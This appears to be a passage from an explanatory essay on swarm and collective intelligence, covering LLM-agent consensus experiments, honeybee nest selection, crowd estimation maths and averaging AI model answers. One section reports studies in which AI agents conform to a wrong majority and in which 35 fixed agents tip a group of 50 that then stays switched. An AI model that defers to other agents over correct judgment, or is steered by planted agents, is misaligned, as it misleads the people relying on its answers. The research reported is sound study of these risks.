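Another experiment made each AI agent a member of a group choosing between two meaningless options. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) described it in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, which *Science Advances* published in 2026 as *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*.

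Half the agents start with one option and half with the other. The program picks an agent at random and shows it a list of all the others, under random names such as "X7v", with the option each supports. The agent then replies with the option it wants to support. The prompt refers to the others as "all your friends" but contains no instruction to agree with anyone, and the agent has no memory of earlier turns. The program repeats this until all the agents agree or each has had about ten turns.

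The researchers used letters for the options because models strongly prefer "yes" to "no". They also swapped the two letters at random during the run. Otherwise the agents might have agreed only because they all had the same slight preference for one letter.

Most of the ten models followed the same rule. If m is the lead of option A, meaning its supporters minus B's supporters, divided by the size of the group, then the chance that the next agent chooses A is

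½ × [tanh(βm) + 1]

Here tanh is a standard S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, and β, called the majority force, measures how strongly an agent follows the crowd. Physicists use the same formula for magnets, in which atoms tend to line up with their neighbours.

In a group of 100 with 60 supporters of A, m is 0.2. If the majority force β is 0.5, the next agent has a 55% chance of choosing A, which is below A's present share, so the lead tends to shrink. If β is 1, the chance is almost exactly 60%. If β is 3, it is 77%, and the lead tends to grow. A group therefore needs a β above 1 for one option to pull ahead, much as the ants at the forked bridge need a sharp enough response to scent.

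Complete agreement takes more than that, especially in a large group. Even when everyone supports A, each agent still has a 1 / (1 + e^(2β)) chance of switching to B, which is 1.8% when β is 2. In a group of 10, most rounds would pass without anyone switching, but in a group of 1,000, about 18 agents would switch in each round, so the group would hardly ever be unanimous. To keep the expected number of switches per round to about one, β has to be at least half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

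For most models, the majority force also weakens as the group grows, and at some size it falls below the threshold for agreement. That size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000, the largest size tested. Groups of 50 running GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku never agreed. GPT-3.5 Turbo did not fit the formula, and sometimes went slightly against a small majority. More capable models could generally reach agreement in larger groups. However, all ten models date from 2023 or 2024, and the figure for GPT-4 Turbo at 1,000 agents comes from a single run.

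The University of Konstanz publicised the study in AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*. The title compares the agents with people, but De Marzo and colleagues did not give people the same task. The supposed human limit of 150 to 200 stable relationships comes from anthropology. Öz (2026) points out in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* that people coordinate through relationships, language and institutions, while these agents only saw a list of choices.

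Agreement can be useful even when neither option is better, as when everyone in a country drives on the same side of the road. But a group choosing between such options can't show better judgement than its members. Real cooperation would also require agents to divide up work, understand what others know and resist a mistaken majority, none of which the experiment tested. De Marzo told Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, that following the majority is an ingredient of coordination, "not coordination itself".

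When a question has one right answer, the same habit can make a group do worse than its members would alone. Dolan describes a follow-up based on the psychologist Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, in which people often gave an obviously wrong answer because the rest of the group had. The models compared the lengths of lines and made no mistakes on their own. When the prompt said that other participants had picked the wrong line, the models began to pick it too, and did so more often when the prompt called the others "scientists" or "judges" than when it called them "kids" or "chatbots".

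De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, replaced the meaningless letters with real opinions, on which the models were already biased. They added a term h for this bias, making the formula ½ × {tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}. On one question about gender, groups of 50 agents running Google's Gemma 3 27B always settled on self-identification if they started evenly divided. If 90% started with the opposite view, nearly every group settled on that view. On renewable energy against fossil fuels, the model's bias was strong enough that groups settled on the side it favoured from any starting point.

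A group pushed to the side it did not favour could also stay there after the pressure ended. The researchers added 35 agents with fixed choices to a group of 50, waited for the group to switch, and then removed the 35, but the group did not switch back. This resembles the ants that kept to the long branch after the short one opened, although the agents had no trail, only one another's current choices. The paper warns that "small numbers" of hostile agents could tip a group, but 35 is a large number relative to a group of 50.

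### Whether language models can form a swarm

The agents in these agreement experiments had no leader, but they were not a swarm in the strict sense because each could see what every other agent had chosen. Members of a swarm have only local information, such as the scent in front of an ant at a fork.

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that come closer to following only local rules. In its game, two agents meet at random and each chooses one of two words, gaining points if the words match and losing points if they don't. Each agent remembers only its last five meetings and never sees the group as a whole. The agents had a reason to match their partners but no instruction to reach a general agreement, yet nearly all the groups ended up using one word. Sometimes it was the word the agents had not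 favoured at the start. Agents running Llama 3.1 individually preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended towards "gay".

So language models can form a swarm in the strict sense, at least for a task this small, but a much simpler machine could have done the same. To simulate large groups, Flint and colleagues recorded how likely the model was to choose each word for every possible memory, then ran the game from this table without calling the model again. The results closely matched those from the model itself. The researchers needed the model only to produce the table, which saved them from writing a rule themselves.

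A language model would be worth using in a swarm if it could handle situations that no one had written a rule for. *Benchmarking LLMs' Swarm intelligence* (2025) tested models on harder tasks in which they could see and communicate only locally. They showed some ability to coordinate but generally struggled to match the robust behaviour of natural swarms. Newer models may do better, and researchers are also trying to train agents to coordinate. *Waggle* (2026) gives 16, 32 or 64 agents the same learned rule for passing messages and sets them 30 tasks, with nine rounds of local communication per task. No agent has a list of the group's members or a record of all its messages.

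Strobel, Dorigo and Fritz (2026), in *How foundation models will revolutionize robot swarms*, argue that language models could help robots deal with surprises. For example, a swarm that comes across a collapsed building could start searching for victims and dividing up the work without having been programmed to. People would also find it easier to instruct and audit robots that communicate in ordinary language. These are proposals rather than results, and the paper lists serious obstacles. Swarm robots usually have little computing power, and a designer who wants a certain group behaviour can program only the individual robots. Reynolds had the second problem even with three short rules. It would probably be worse with a language model in each robot, because the model's replies are harder to predict.

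Strobel and colleagues therefore also suggest using a language model to turn a description of what the swarm should do into code for each robot. People could test the code in simulation before the robots ran it. The robots would not need to consult a language model at every step, so they could react as fast as any others. They might also carry a model on board to write new code during a mission, for instance if they came to a staircase and had no program for climbing it. That would make the swarm more adaptable, but no one could check the new code before the robots used it.

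## Honeybees choosing a new nest

Unlike the AI agents in the agreement experiments, which chose between meaningless letters, a honeybee swarm can choose a bad nest, and its survival may depend on the choice. In late spring or early summer, a colony that has outgrown its nest divides. The old queen leaves with at least half the workers, and up to 10,000 bees settle in a cluster on a nearby branch. A few hundred scouts look for a new home while the rest keep still to save energy.

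The German zoologist Martin Lindauer discovered in the 1950s how the scouts report what they find. Outside his institute in Munich, he noticed bees on the surface of a swarm performing the waggle dance, which foragers use inside the hive to report food. These dancers carried no nectar or pollen. Lindauer marked each one with a dot of paint and noted the place its dance indicated. At first the dances indicated many places, but the number fell hour by hour until only one was left, and then the swarm took off. When he managed to run along beneath it, it always went to a cavity at the spot the last dances had indicated. Thomas Seeley, Kirk Visscher and Kevin Passino recount this work in *Group Decision Making in Honey Bee Swarms*, a 2006 American Scientist article, and describe their own experiments on how the bees narrow many sites to one.

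### From search to flight

The scouts search separately. They prefer a cavity of more than 20 litres, several metres up, with a small entrance that faces south. One swarm filmed in July 1997 considered 11 sites over three days, and none had a clear lead for the first half of that time.

A scout that finds a suitable cavity returns to the cluster and dances. She runs forward while waggling her body, circles back and repeats the run. The angle and duration of the run indicate the direction and distance of the site, respectively. She performs more circuits for a better site. On her first return, she may perform 100 or more for an excellent site, but only a dozen or so for a mediocre one.

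A bee that follows the dance flies out and inspects the site herself, and dances for it only if she also finds it good enough. Most scouts visit only one site, according to *How Approaches to Animal Swarm Intelligence Can Improve the Study*, so few could compare two. The swarm compares sites through recruitment: better sites get longer dances, which bring more inspectors, some of whom dance in turn.

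This is positive feedback, as on an ant trail, but each bee's support runs out. A scout returns to her site several times and dances after each visit, with about 15 fewer circuits every time. A scout whose first dance has 90 circuits will perform 90 + 75 + 60 + 45 + 30 + 15 = 315 in all, while one who starts with 30 will perform only 30 + 15 = 45. A threefold difference in the first dance becomes a sevenfold difference in the total, because the total grows roughly with the square of the number of circuits in the first dance. Scouts stop visiting a site soon after they stop dancing for it, so a mediocre site loses its supporters quickly unless new ones keep arriving.

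Seeley and his colleagues varied this decline in a computer model. The swarm took longer to decide when dances shrank faster than they do in nature. When dances shrank more slowly, two sites often gathered enough support at the same time and the swarm split.

Scouts also interrupt one another. In experiments published in 2012, Seeley, Visscher and colleagues offered swarms two identical nest boxes and marked visitors to one pink and visitors to the other yellow. A scout sometimes butted a dancer with her head and gave a short beep, known as the stop signal. While a swarm was still choosing between the boxes, 213 of the 237 signals that the researchers matched to a marked bee came from a scout marked with a different colour from the dancer's. At this stage, 66% of dancers received stop signals, compared with 26% when the swarm had only one box.

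The stop signals, in which a scout butts a dancer, came mostly near the end of a dance, even a long one, which suggests that they made the dancer stop. The researchers didn't test a live swarm without stop signals, so the evidence that swarms need them comes from a mathematical model. In the model, two equally good sites could hold equal support indefinitely if scouts signalled too rarely or signalled dancers for both sites alike. When scouts often signalled dancers for the rival site, one of the two sites won at random. If one site was sufficiently better, it won.

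A swarm can act before all its dancers agree. *Choosing a home* (Seeley and Visscher, 2003) reports that swarms began preparing to fly once 10 to 15 or more scouts were at one box at the same time. This number is the quorum, the number of members that must support an option before the group acts on it. One swarm began preparing to fly twice while its dancers were almost evenly divided between two boxes. Scouts spend most of their time back at the cluster, so 15 bees at a box means about 150 are visiting it in all.

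Seeley and Visscher then tested the idea by making a quorum harder to reach. They put five identical boxes side by side, so that scouts drawn to the place spread out among them. Four swarms took off after an average of 442 minutes, compared with 196 minutes with a single box. In the computer model, a smaller quorum made decisions faster but less accurate, and a quorum of 15 to 20 gave a good balance of speed and accuracy. In 2006, researchers still did not know how a scout senses the number of bees around her.

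When scouts sense a quorum, they return to the cluster and press themselves against other bees while vibrating their wing muscles. This signal, called piping, prompts the resting bees to shiver until their flight muscles reach about 35°C. The warm-up usually takes an hour or more, which is normally long enough for the remaining dancers to converge on the chosen site. Seeley and his colleagues watched swarms take off before the dancers had converged. These swarms could not fly away, probably because the scouts were steering in different directions. Bees in this situation have to settle and continue choosing a site.

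### Five boxes on an island

Seeley and Susannah Buhrman tested whether swarms choose the best site on Appledore Island, off the coast of Maine, which has few trees and therefore few other places to nest. They first needed a box that swarms would move to only if they had nothing better. A 40-litre box with a small entrance attracted many scouts, but they left when the researchers doubled the size of the entrance. A 15-litre box with the small entrance met the requirement.

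They then gave each of five swarms a choice of one 40-litre box and four 15-litre boxes, all 250 metres from the cluster. The 40-litre box, which was the better nest site, was in a different position each time, and the people counting scouts did not know which box it was. Four of the five swarms chose it. Swarms choosing at random would do that well less than 1% of the time, but with only five trials, the result is compatible with a success rate anywhere from about 30% to 99%. newDemocracy's *Honeybee Democracy* quotes Seeley's more popular figure of "about 90 percent of the time in my experiments".

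Scouts did not find the good box first in any of the five trials. In two trials, they had been visiting a mediocre box for about four hours before any scout found the good one, and both swarms still chose the good box. By contrast, an ant colony can get stuck on the long branch after that branch has had a head start of half an hour. A swarm that moved to the first acceptable site it found would have chosen wrongly in all five trials, so by that comparison the bees show collective intelligence.

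In the trial that failed, scouts found the good box but hardly danced for it, so the swarm had almost no information about its best option. Seeley and Buhrman could not explain why the scouts danced so little. Calling the box "best" is also somewhat circular, because the researchers learned which boxes were good by seeing which ones bees preferred. They had not yet measured whether colonies survive better in larger boxes.

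### What happens without copying, or without checking

List, Elsholtz and Seeley (2009), in *Independence and interdependence in collective decision making*, used a computer model to work out why the bees choose so well. It has 200 scouts and five sites with qualities of 3, 5, 7, 9 and 10. In each period, a scout that is not dancing has this chance of finding a particular site and starting to dance for it:

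(1 − λ) × π + λ × f

Here π is her chance of finding the site unaided, which is 5% for each site, and f is the share of all scouts now dancing for it. The weight λ (lambda) runs from 0 to 1 and sets how much other bees' dances guide her search. If λ is 0.8 and 20% of the scouts are dancing for a site, her chance of finding it is 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 20% = 17%. If no scouts are dancing for it, her chance is 1%.

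She then dances for a time that depends on her own assessment of the site, which is its true quality multiplied by a random error. Good judges are typically within about 20% of the true quality, while poor judges may rate a site of quality 10 anywhere from about 4 to 27.

List and colleagues ran each version 250 times and counted the dancers after 300 periods. A site won narrowly if it had the most dancers. It won clearly if it had more than twice as many as any other site and more than a fifth of the scouts were dancing. The table gives the share of runs in which the best site won, and the narrow wins include the clear ones.

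| Weight of others' dances (λ) | Good judges, clear win | Good judges, at least a narrow win | Poor judges, clear win | Poor judges, at least a narrow win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 98% | 100% | 80% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 42% | 90% | 38% | 88% |
| 0.2 | 4% | 70% | 3% | 76% |

Following one another's dances mainly helps the bees agree. When λ is 0.2, the best site still has the most dancers in at least 70% of runs, so an outsider who counted the dancers would usually pick it. But the bees have no one to count for them, and their support is too scattered for a clear win. When λ is 0, dancing continues for several sites and no clear winner emerges. When λ is 1, scouts look only where others are already dancing, so they never find a site, because no bee is dancing at the start.

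List and colleagues then kept λ at 0.8 but made the scouts copy dances without checking the site, so the length of a dance no longer depended on the site's quality. The bees still reached agreement, but in the run the paper illustrates, nearly all the support suddenly went to the second-worst site, and another run could have ended with any of the others. Similarly, if people in a strange town all pick the fullest restaurant, they may all end up in the worst one on the street because of where the first few happened to sit.

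The bees avoid both problems because scouts tell one another where to look, but each judges the site for itself. Even poor judges do well this way, since one scout's overestimate brings more inspectors to a site but doesn't affect their conclusions. The model leaves out stop signals and the shortening of repeated dances, so it doesn't show how much those add in a real swarm. It does show that shared search and separate judgement can be enough for a swarm to choose well when the two best sites are close in quality.

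### A swarm that pools evidence

According to Smithsonian Magazine, the bees' decision-making is "a prime example of what scientists call swarm intelligence". Seeley originally called his book *Swarm Intelligence*, then changed the title to *Honeybee Democracy*. The Cornell Daily Sun attributes the change to the spirit of the times and mentions the Arab Spring, although the book came out a few months before it began.

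Honeybees choosing a nest fit the description of swarm intelligence because every bee acts on local information, from the dance in front of her, the cavity she is inspecting or the crowd around her, and the queen has no part in the decision. Their choice is also an example of collective intelligence. Most theories of why groups judge well, including Condorcet's on majority votes, require members to gather evidence separately and not simply repeat one another's mistakes. The scouts largely do so, even though they influence which sites the others see.

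Ants at the forked bridge do not meet this condition. An ant that follows a trail adds scent to it without judging whether the route is short, much like a bee in the model that copies a dance. The AI agents that followed the majority also added to an option's lead just because they saw it was ahead. A scout bee that follows a dance, by contrast, adds her support only if the site passes her own inspection.

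A scout's waggle dance directs other bees to a cavity so that they can check it themselves. This serves some of the same purpose as giving reasons, although the scout cannot explain, for example, that the cavity is roomy but damp. The bees therefore show that a group can pool evidence without discussion, as long as its members can inspect the options for themselves. However, they cannot reconsider what makes a good nest, because natural selection set those criteria.

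### Lessons for committees

Seeley's *Honeybee Democracy* ends with five lessons for human groups. As the Scottish beekeeper Tony Harris explains in *Democracy*, they are to choose members with shared interests and mutual respect, limit the leader's influence, look for diverse solutions, pool knowledge through debate, and use a quorum to finish in good time. Seeley applied them when he ran his department at Cornell. He encouraged frank debate and held secret ballots, including straw polls to see how close the group was to agreement. He thought the department's decisions improved, but this is one chairman's impression, not the result of a controlled test.

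Bees dance in full view of the others, whereas Seeley's method uses a secret ballot. HuffPost argues that the ballot may be the most important part of the method, because people feel a strong need to conform. A scout avoids copying others by inspecting the site herself, but a junior professor who has just heard the head of department speak may need a secret ballot to avoid it. Seeley copied the effect of the bees' behaviour with a different procedure.

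The straw polls are less like the bees than Harris suggests. When a poll showed that the group was close to agreement, the few members on the losing side would usually switch to make the department unanimous. Harris writes that this is "exactly what the bees do", but most scouts for a losing site stop dancing, and the winning site gains mainly from scouts that had not yet committed to any site. A professor who switches because of a poll is following the majority, which the bees avoid by inspecting sites separately. Following the majority does little harm at the end of a long debate, but an early poll could end the debate before someone mentions an important fact.

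The comparison is weakest when members want different things. The scouts are sisters, and none can survive without the colony, as Times Higher Education's *Honeybee Democracy* points out, so a scout has nothing to gain by dancing 100 circuits for a poor site. A committee member who wants a friend to get the job may greatly exaggerate the friend's merits, and the others may not have time to check. Seeley addresses his advice to groups whose members have common interests, according to *Honeybee democracies offer insights, says new book* (2010), Cornell's announcement of his book.

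A group can pool what it knows even when its members have different interests. Schulte (2010), in *Information aggregation and preference heterogeneity in committees*, analysed a committee that talks before voting on two options, and found that its members can share all their information if everyone has some information and they all know one another's preferences. For example, if members know that a colleague favours cheap buildings, they can take that into account when she calls one adequate. Hidden interests are more dangerous, and honeybees are no guide to dealing with them because bees have no hidden interests.

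In *The New Fable of the Bees*, published in The New Republic, the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule complains that Seeley's chapter on people relies too much on town meetings and faculty meetings. He sees more promise in courts with several judges, regulatory agencies, research departments and committees that recruit executives. The bees' method suits a group that shares a goal, has no fixed list of options, and must decide quickly and well. A recruiting committee could let members freely suggest candidates to one another, then have each member score every serious candidate before hearing anyone else's score.

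Vermeule accepts that many human groups have deep conflicts, but argues that they tend to split into like-minded groups or drive out dissenters, so most conflict ends up between groups rather than within them. That would make the bees' method easier to use, but Seeley's third lesson harder to follow, since people who want the same things often know the same things. Even a friendly committee may have to decide what it is looking for. Scouts never argue about whether a nest should be large, but people choosing a new office may disagree about whether low rent matters more than a short commute, and inspecting more offices won't settle that.

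## Crowds estimating a quantity

The weight of an ox has one right answer, unlike the choice of an office, where people may want different things. At a cattle show in Plymouth in 1906, visitors paid sixpence each to guess what a fat ox would weigh after it was slaughtered and dressed. Some were butchers and farmers who knew cattle well, while others had little knowledge to guide them. The statistician Francis Galton borrowed the entry cards and reported in *Vox Populi* (1907) that the median of the 787 legible guesses was 1,207 pounds. The dressed ox weighed 1,198 pounds, so the median was 9 pounds, or 0.8%, too high.

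Copying errors made Galton's figures for the middle guess and the ox's weight slightly wrong. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went back to Galton's worksheets and found that the middle guess was 1,208 pounds and the ox weighed 1,197. Galton preferred the middle guess, or median, on democratic grounds, because a majority of voters would reject any other figure as too high or too low. After a reader asked about the ordinary average, or mean, he calculated it as 1,197 pounds, exactly the ox's weight. Only one competitor had guessed that weight, and nobody could have known beforehand who it would be.

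James Surowiecki's 2004 book *The Wisdom of Crowds* opens with this contest, and its title has become the usual name for the effect. One contest is too little evidence to judge how reliable crowds are, but some short mathematics shows when to expect them to estimate well.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet's result applies to questions with two possible answers, such as whether the ox weighs more than 1,200 pounds. Suppose three voters are each right 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The chance that all three are right is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 21.6%. Exactly two can be right in three ways, each with a chance of 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 14.4%, which adds 43.2%. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. With 11 such voters the figure is 75%, and with 101 it is about 98%.

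The theorem works in reverse if voters are more often wrong than right. Three voters who are each right 40% of the time reach the right answer by majority only 35.2% of the time, and 101 of them almost never do. This could happen with a question that misleads most people, such as whether Sydney is the capital of Australia. The theorem also requires voters to decide independently. If each voter alone would be right 60% of the time, but the second and third always copy the first, the majority is still right only 60% of the time.

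### Why an average beats its typical member

For numerical guesses, there is an exact relation between the crowd's error and the errors of its members. Let x be one person's guess, m the mean of all the guesses and t the truth. The person's error has two parts:

x − t = (x − m) + (m − t)

The first part is the person's distance from the crowd's mean, and the second is the crowd's own error, which is the same for everyone. Squaring both sides gives

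(x − t)² = (x − m)² + (m − t)² + 2(x − m)(m − t)

Now average this over the whole crowd. The last term disappears, because distances from a mean always add up to zero. The average of (x − m)² is the variance of the guesses, a measure of their spread. What remains can be rearranged as

crowd's squared error = average individual squared error − spread

The social scientist Scott Page named this the diversity prediction theorem. If the true value is 100 and three people guess 80, 110 and 125, their mean guess is 105.

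| Guess | Squared distance from the truth (100) | Squared distance from the mean (105) |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 400 | 625 |
| 110 | 100 | 25 |
| 125 | 625 | 400 |
| Average | 375 | 350 |

The difference between the two averages is 25, which is the square of the crowd's error of 5.

The crowd beats all three members in this example, but it won't always. If the guesses were 110, 120 and 130, the mean would be 20 too high and the first person only 10 too high. The theorem guarantees only that the mean has a smaller squared error than its members have on average, unless they all guess the same number. At Plymouth, the crowd's mean had no error, so the individual errors came entirely from the spread of the guesses. The standard deviation of the guesses, which is the square root of the variance, was 61.9 pounds, so competitors typically missed by about that much.

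According to the formula, a wider spread of guesses makes a crowd more accurate only if the average individual error rises by less than the spread does. If the person who guessed 125 had said 185, the spread would have risen from 350 to 1,950, but the average individual error would have risen more, from 375 to 2,575. The crowd would then have been off by 25 instead of 5.

### How a thousand judges can be worth two

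The theorem describes guesses that people have already made. A crowd's accuracy on the next question depends on its correlated errors, the mistakes its members tend to share. For example, an ox with an unusually thick coat might lead most of the competitors to guess too high.

Suppose each judge's error is zero on average over many questions and has variance s², and any two judges' errors have the same correlation r, between 0 and 1. Each error then behaves like the sum of a shared part with variance r × s² and a private part with variance (1 − r) × s². Averaging the guesses of n judges leaves the shared part as it was, but divides the variance of the private part by n. The variance of the average's error is therefore

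s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

If the correlation r between judges' errors is 0.5 and each judge's error has variance s², the average of a thousand estimates has a variance of s²(0.5 + 0.0005), or 0.5005s². The average of two independent estimates has almost the same variance, s²/2. Adding a million more correlated judges would barely help, because averaging can't reduce the variance below that of 1/r independent judges.

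| Correlation between errors | 3 judges are worth | 10 judges are worth | 1,000 judges are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 independent judges | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

Even a slight correlation between people's errors makes a large crowd's average much less accurate. If the errors of the 787 competitors at Plymouth had been independent, their mean would typically have missed by about 2 pounds. With a correlation of 0.1, it would typically have missed by about 20. The exact result suggests that shared errors were small, although luck could also explain it.

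### Seeing other people's guesses

Errors can become correlated when people see what others have guessed. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested this with 144 students in Zurich, in groups of 12. The students answered six questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had officially registered in 2006. They answered each question five times and earned money for coming close. Between answers to the same question, they saw nothing, the group's mean or all 12 guesses.

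The ordinary mean was a poor guide on these questions because a few students guessed far too high. Switzerland had registered 9,272 assaults, but the mean of the first guesses was 135,051. Lorenz and colleagues therefore used the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the guesses and so gives less weight to huge ones. The geometric mean of 10 and 1,000, for example, is 100. For the assaults, the geometric mean was 6,039. For the murders, it was 174, and the true number was 198.

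When students saw other people's guesses, their own guesses moved much closer together and they became more confident, but the crowd's error hardly changed. The truth often ended up near the edge of the group's guesses, so an official who asked such a group for advice might have heard close agreement on a wrong number. Unlike a scout bee, which can inspect a nest site itself, a student who saw a mean guess of 800 murders had no way to check it.

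But the students themselves had benefited, because the theorem implies that if the spread falls and the crowd's error stays the same, the average individual error must also fall. Pilgrim and Becker (2024), in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, reanalysed six experiments and found that the guesses moved closer together in 90% of 2,236 trials. Individuals usually became more accurate, even when their group's mean became less so. Influence can therefore help people who will act on their own revised guesses without helping an outsider who wants only the average.

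Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, found that social influence could also improve a group's average estimate. They asked groups of 40 people online to estimate quantities such as the calories in a meal or the share of a crowd wearing hats. Everyone guessed once and then had two chances to revise. In the decentralised networks, each person saw the mean guess of four neighbours. In the centralised networks, one person saw the mean guess of everyone else, and everyone else saw only that person's guess. People in a control group revised their guesses without seeing anyone else's.

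The table gives the error of the group's mean, measured in standard deviations of the first guesses. It splits the centralised cases by whether the central person's first guess was on the same side of the mean as the truth.

| | First guesses | After two revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Control group | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Four neighbours each | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Central person on the side of the truth | 0.56 | 0.32 |
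| Central person on the other side | 0.84 | 1.01 |

In the decentralised networks, the mean improved in 12 of 13 groups because people whose first guesses were accurate tended to change them less. Suppose the truth is 100, one person guesses 100 and two guess 130, for a mean of 120. If the first person doesn't move and the others come down to 115, the mean falls to 110. This can happen even if nobody knows whose guess is accurate. In a centralised network, the result depends much more on the first guess of the person at the centre.

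The size of the two studies is a more likely reason for their different results than the centralisation of one network, since every student in Zurich saw the same information and had the same standing. The improvement in the decentralised networks was small, and Becker and colleagues had 59 group estimates to detect it with, from groups of 40. Lorenz and colleagues had 24 for each condition, from groups of 12, though they did see the crowd's error fall slightly, especially when students saw the mean. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, Becker's 2018 doctoral dissertation, cites a reanalysis of the Zurich data in which the more accurate students had again revised their guesses less. The mechanism that improved the larger groups therefore seems to have operated in Zurich too.

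The studies also measured success differently. Becker and colleagues used the ordinary mean, which can improve a great deal when someone with a wild guess moves towards the rest. The Zurich study used the geometric mean, which already gave wild guesses less weight and so had less room to improve. The Zurich students who were shown the group's mean saw the ordinary one, which wild guesses had inflated. This pulled their own guesses upwards, which happened to help a little because the geometric mean had started out too low.

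Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that the best distribution of influence depends on the question. When the first guesses are roughly symmetrical, groups do better if everyone has equal influence. When a few guesses are enormous, it can help to give some people more influence, because an equal average includes every extreme guess, whereas a person picked at random is unlikely to have made one. The improvement in the group's mean is also unreliable. In a later experiment on financial forecasts, Becker found no clear gain for the group, although individuals again became more accurate.

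### Averaging the answers of AI models

A language model's output is partly random, so it can give thirty different answers to the same question. In *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd*, Brenne and Meske (2026) tested whether averaging such answers improves the estimate. They asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 eight questions whose answers the models were unlikely to have memorised. Five called for rough estimates, such as the cost of rebuilding the New York subway. The other three gave past figures for an unnamed company and asked for its share price or number of subscribers in 2024.

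Each model answered every question 30 times. Brenne and Meske collected a separate pool of 30 answers to each question, ten from each model. No answer could influence another, so the models could not follow a majority as the agents in the agreement experiments did. The table shows the percentage errors averaged over all eight questions.

| Source of the 30 answers | Typical error of one answer | Error of the mean answer | Reduction |
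|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 33.6% | 29.1% | 13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5% | 60.9% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34.5% | 31.7% | 8% |
| Ten from each model | 33.3% | 22.0% | 34% |

Copies of one model therefore reduced the error by about a tenth, and a mixture of three models reduced it by about a third. The subway question strongly affects these figures, because Gemini's answers to it were typically wrong by more than 400%. Without that question, the reductions are 20% for GPT-5, 41% for Gemini, 9% for Claude and 34% for the mixture, and Gemini's average is slightly more accurate than the mixture's. These figures are rough because there were only eight questions, but they suggest that copies help most when a model's answers vary widely around the truth.

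All 30 of Claude's estimates of one company's share price were below the true price of about $185. Their mean was about $143, and because every error was in the same direction, averaging did not reduce the error. The estimates were also close together, with a standard deviation of less than $7, so anyone who took agreement as a sign of accuracy would have been badly misled, as would the official consulting a group in Zurich.

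A second model can help if it tends to make the opposite mistake. On a question about restaurant spending, GPT-5's estimates were usually too high and Claude's too low, and the pooled answer was off by only 6%. But all three models' estimates were usually too low for both share prices, and the pooled answers were off by 11% and 15%.

There is less evidence about varying the prompt. Brenne and Meske used fixed wording for each type of question and suggest that future researchers ask models to adopt different personas or methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Wu and colleagues, who found that a model's answers to a task were unusually alike and that changing the prompt or the amount of randomness did not solve the problem. A new prompt doesn't change what the model learned in training, but it might help if it made the model work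 out the answer differently, for example by estimating a subway's cost from the length of its tunnels instead of the city's budget. How much accuracy that would add is an open question.

Models from different companies don't necessarily make independent errors either. Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Some of this agreement is expected, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. More worryingly, the more accurate the models were, the more their errors coincided, even between companies. This also makes it risky to have one model mark another's work, because a marker that makes the same mistake will count it as correct.

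*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between two models' errors. By the formula above, three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent judges, and to at most 1.3 however many such models are added. All three also tended to overestimate the chance of a yes, and averaging their forecasts cannot remove this shared bias.

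The figure of 0.77 probably makes the models look more alike than they are. Spiro calculated each error by subtracting the outcome, 1 for yes or 0 for no, from the forecast. Two forecasters who said 50% every time would have perfectly correlated errors by this measure, even if neither held any mistaken belief. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but they come from another study, so the comparison is only approximate. The models are also several generations old. Newer ones are more accurate, but their remaining errors may be even more alike if the pattern Kim and colleagues found still holds.

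If many people consult the same few models, the people's errors could become correlated too. Spiro looked for this in 179 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that were open both before and after ChatGPT appeared. The human forecasts had moved towards the models' forecasts, but they had also moved towards the truth, which could explain the whole shift. The study was too small to rule out a modest effect, and its forecasters were unusually skilled. People with less practice might rely on a model more.

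### An average is not a swarm

Collective intelligence is a better term than swarm intelligence for the averaging of independent estimates. The average was more accurate than a typical answer, but the thirty members of the crowd did not respond to one another or leave traces for later members to follow. The researchers collected the answers and calculated the mean in a spreadsheet. Some papers still use the other term. Brenne and Meske call such averaging "the core mechanism underlying swarm intelligence", and Lorenz and colleagues list "swarm intelligence" among their keywords. Becker's dissertation uses "collected intelligence" for combining independent guesses and "collective intelligence" for what groups achieve when their members influence one another.

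The decentralised networks of 40 people are more like swarms. Each person responded to four neighbours and no one saw the whole group, yet the guesses still converged around a slightly more accurate mean. Brenne and Meske themselves propose letting models interact before anyone averages their answers, which they say would be closer to how biological swarms work.

The choice of term affects where someone would look for a fault. A swarm can fail because an early mistake spreads from member to member, as when ants keep to the long branch, and weakening the feedback may help. The thirty answers about the share price involved no feedback. They were all too low from the start, so the only remedy was to find a member that would not make the same mistake.

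## Online platforms that call groups of people swarms

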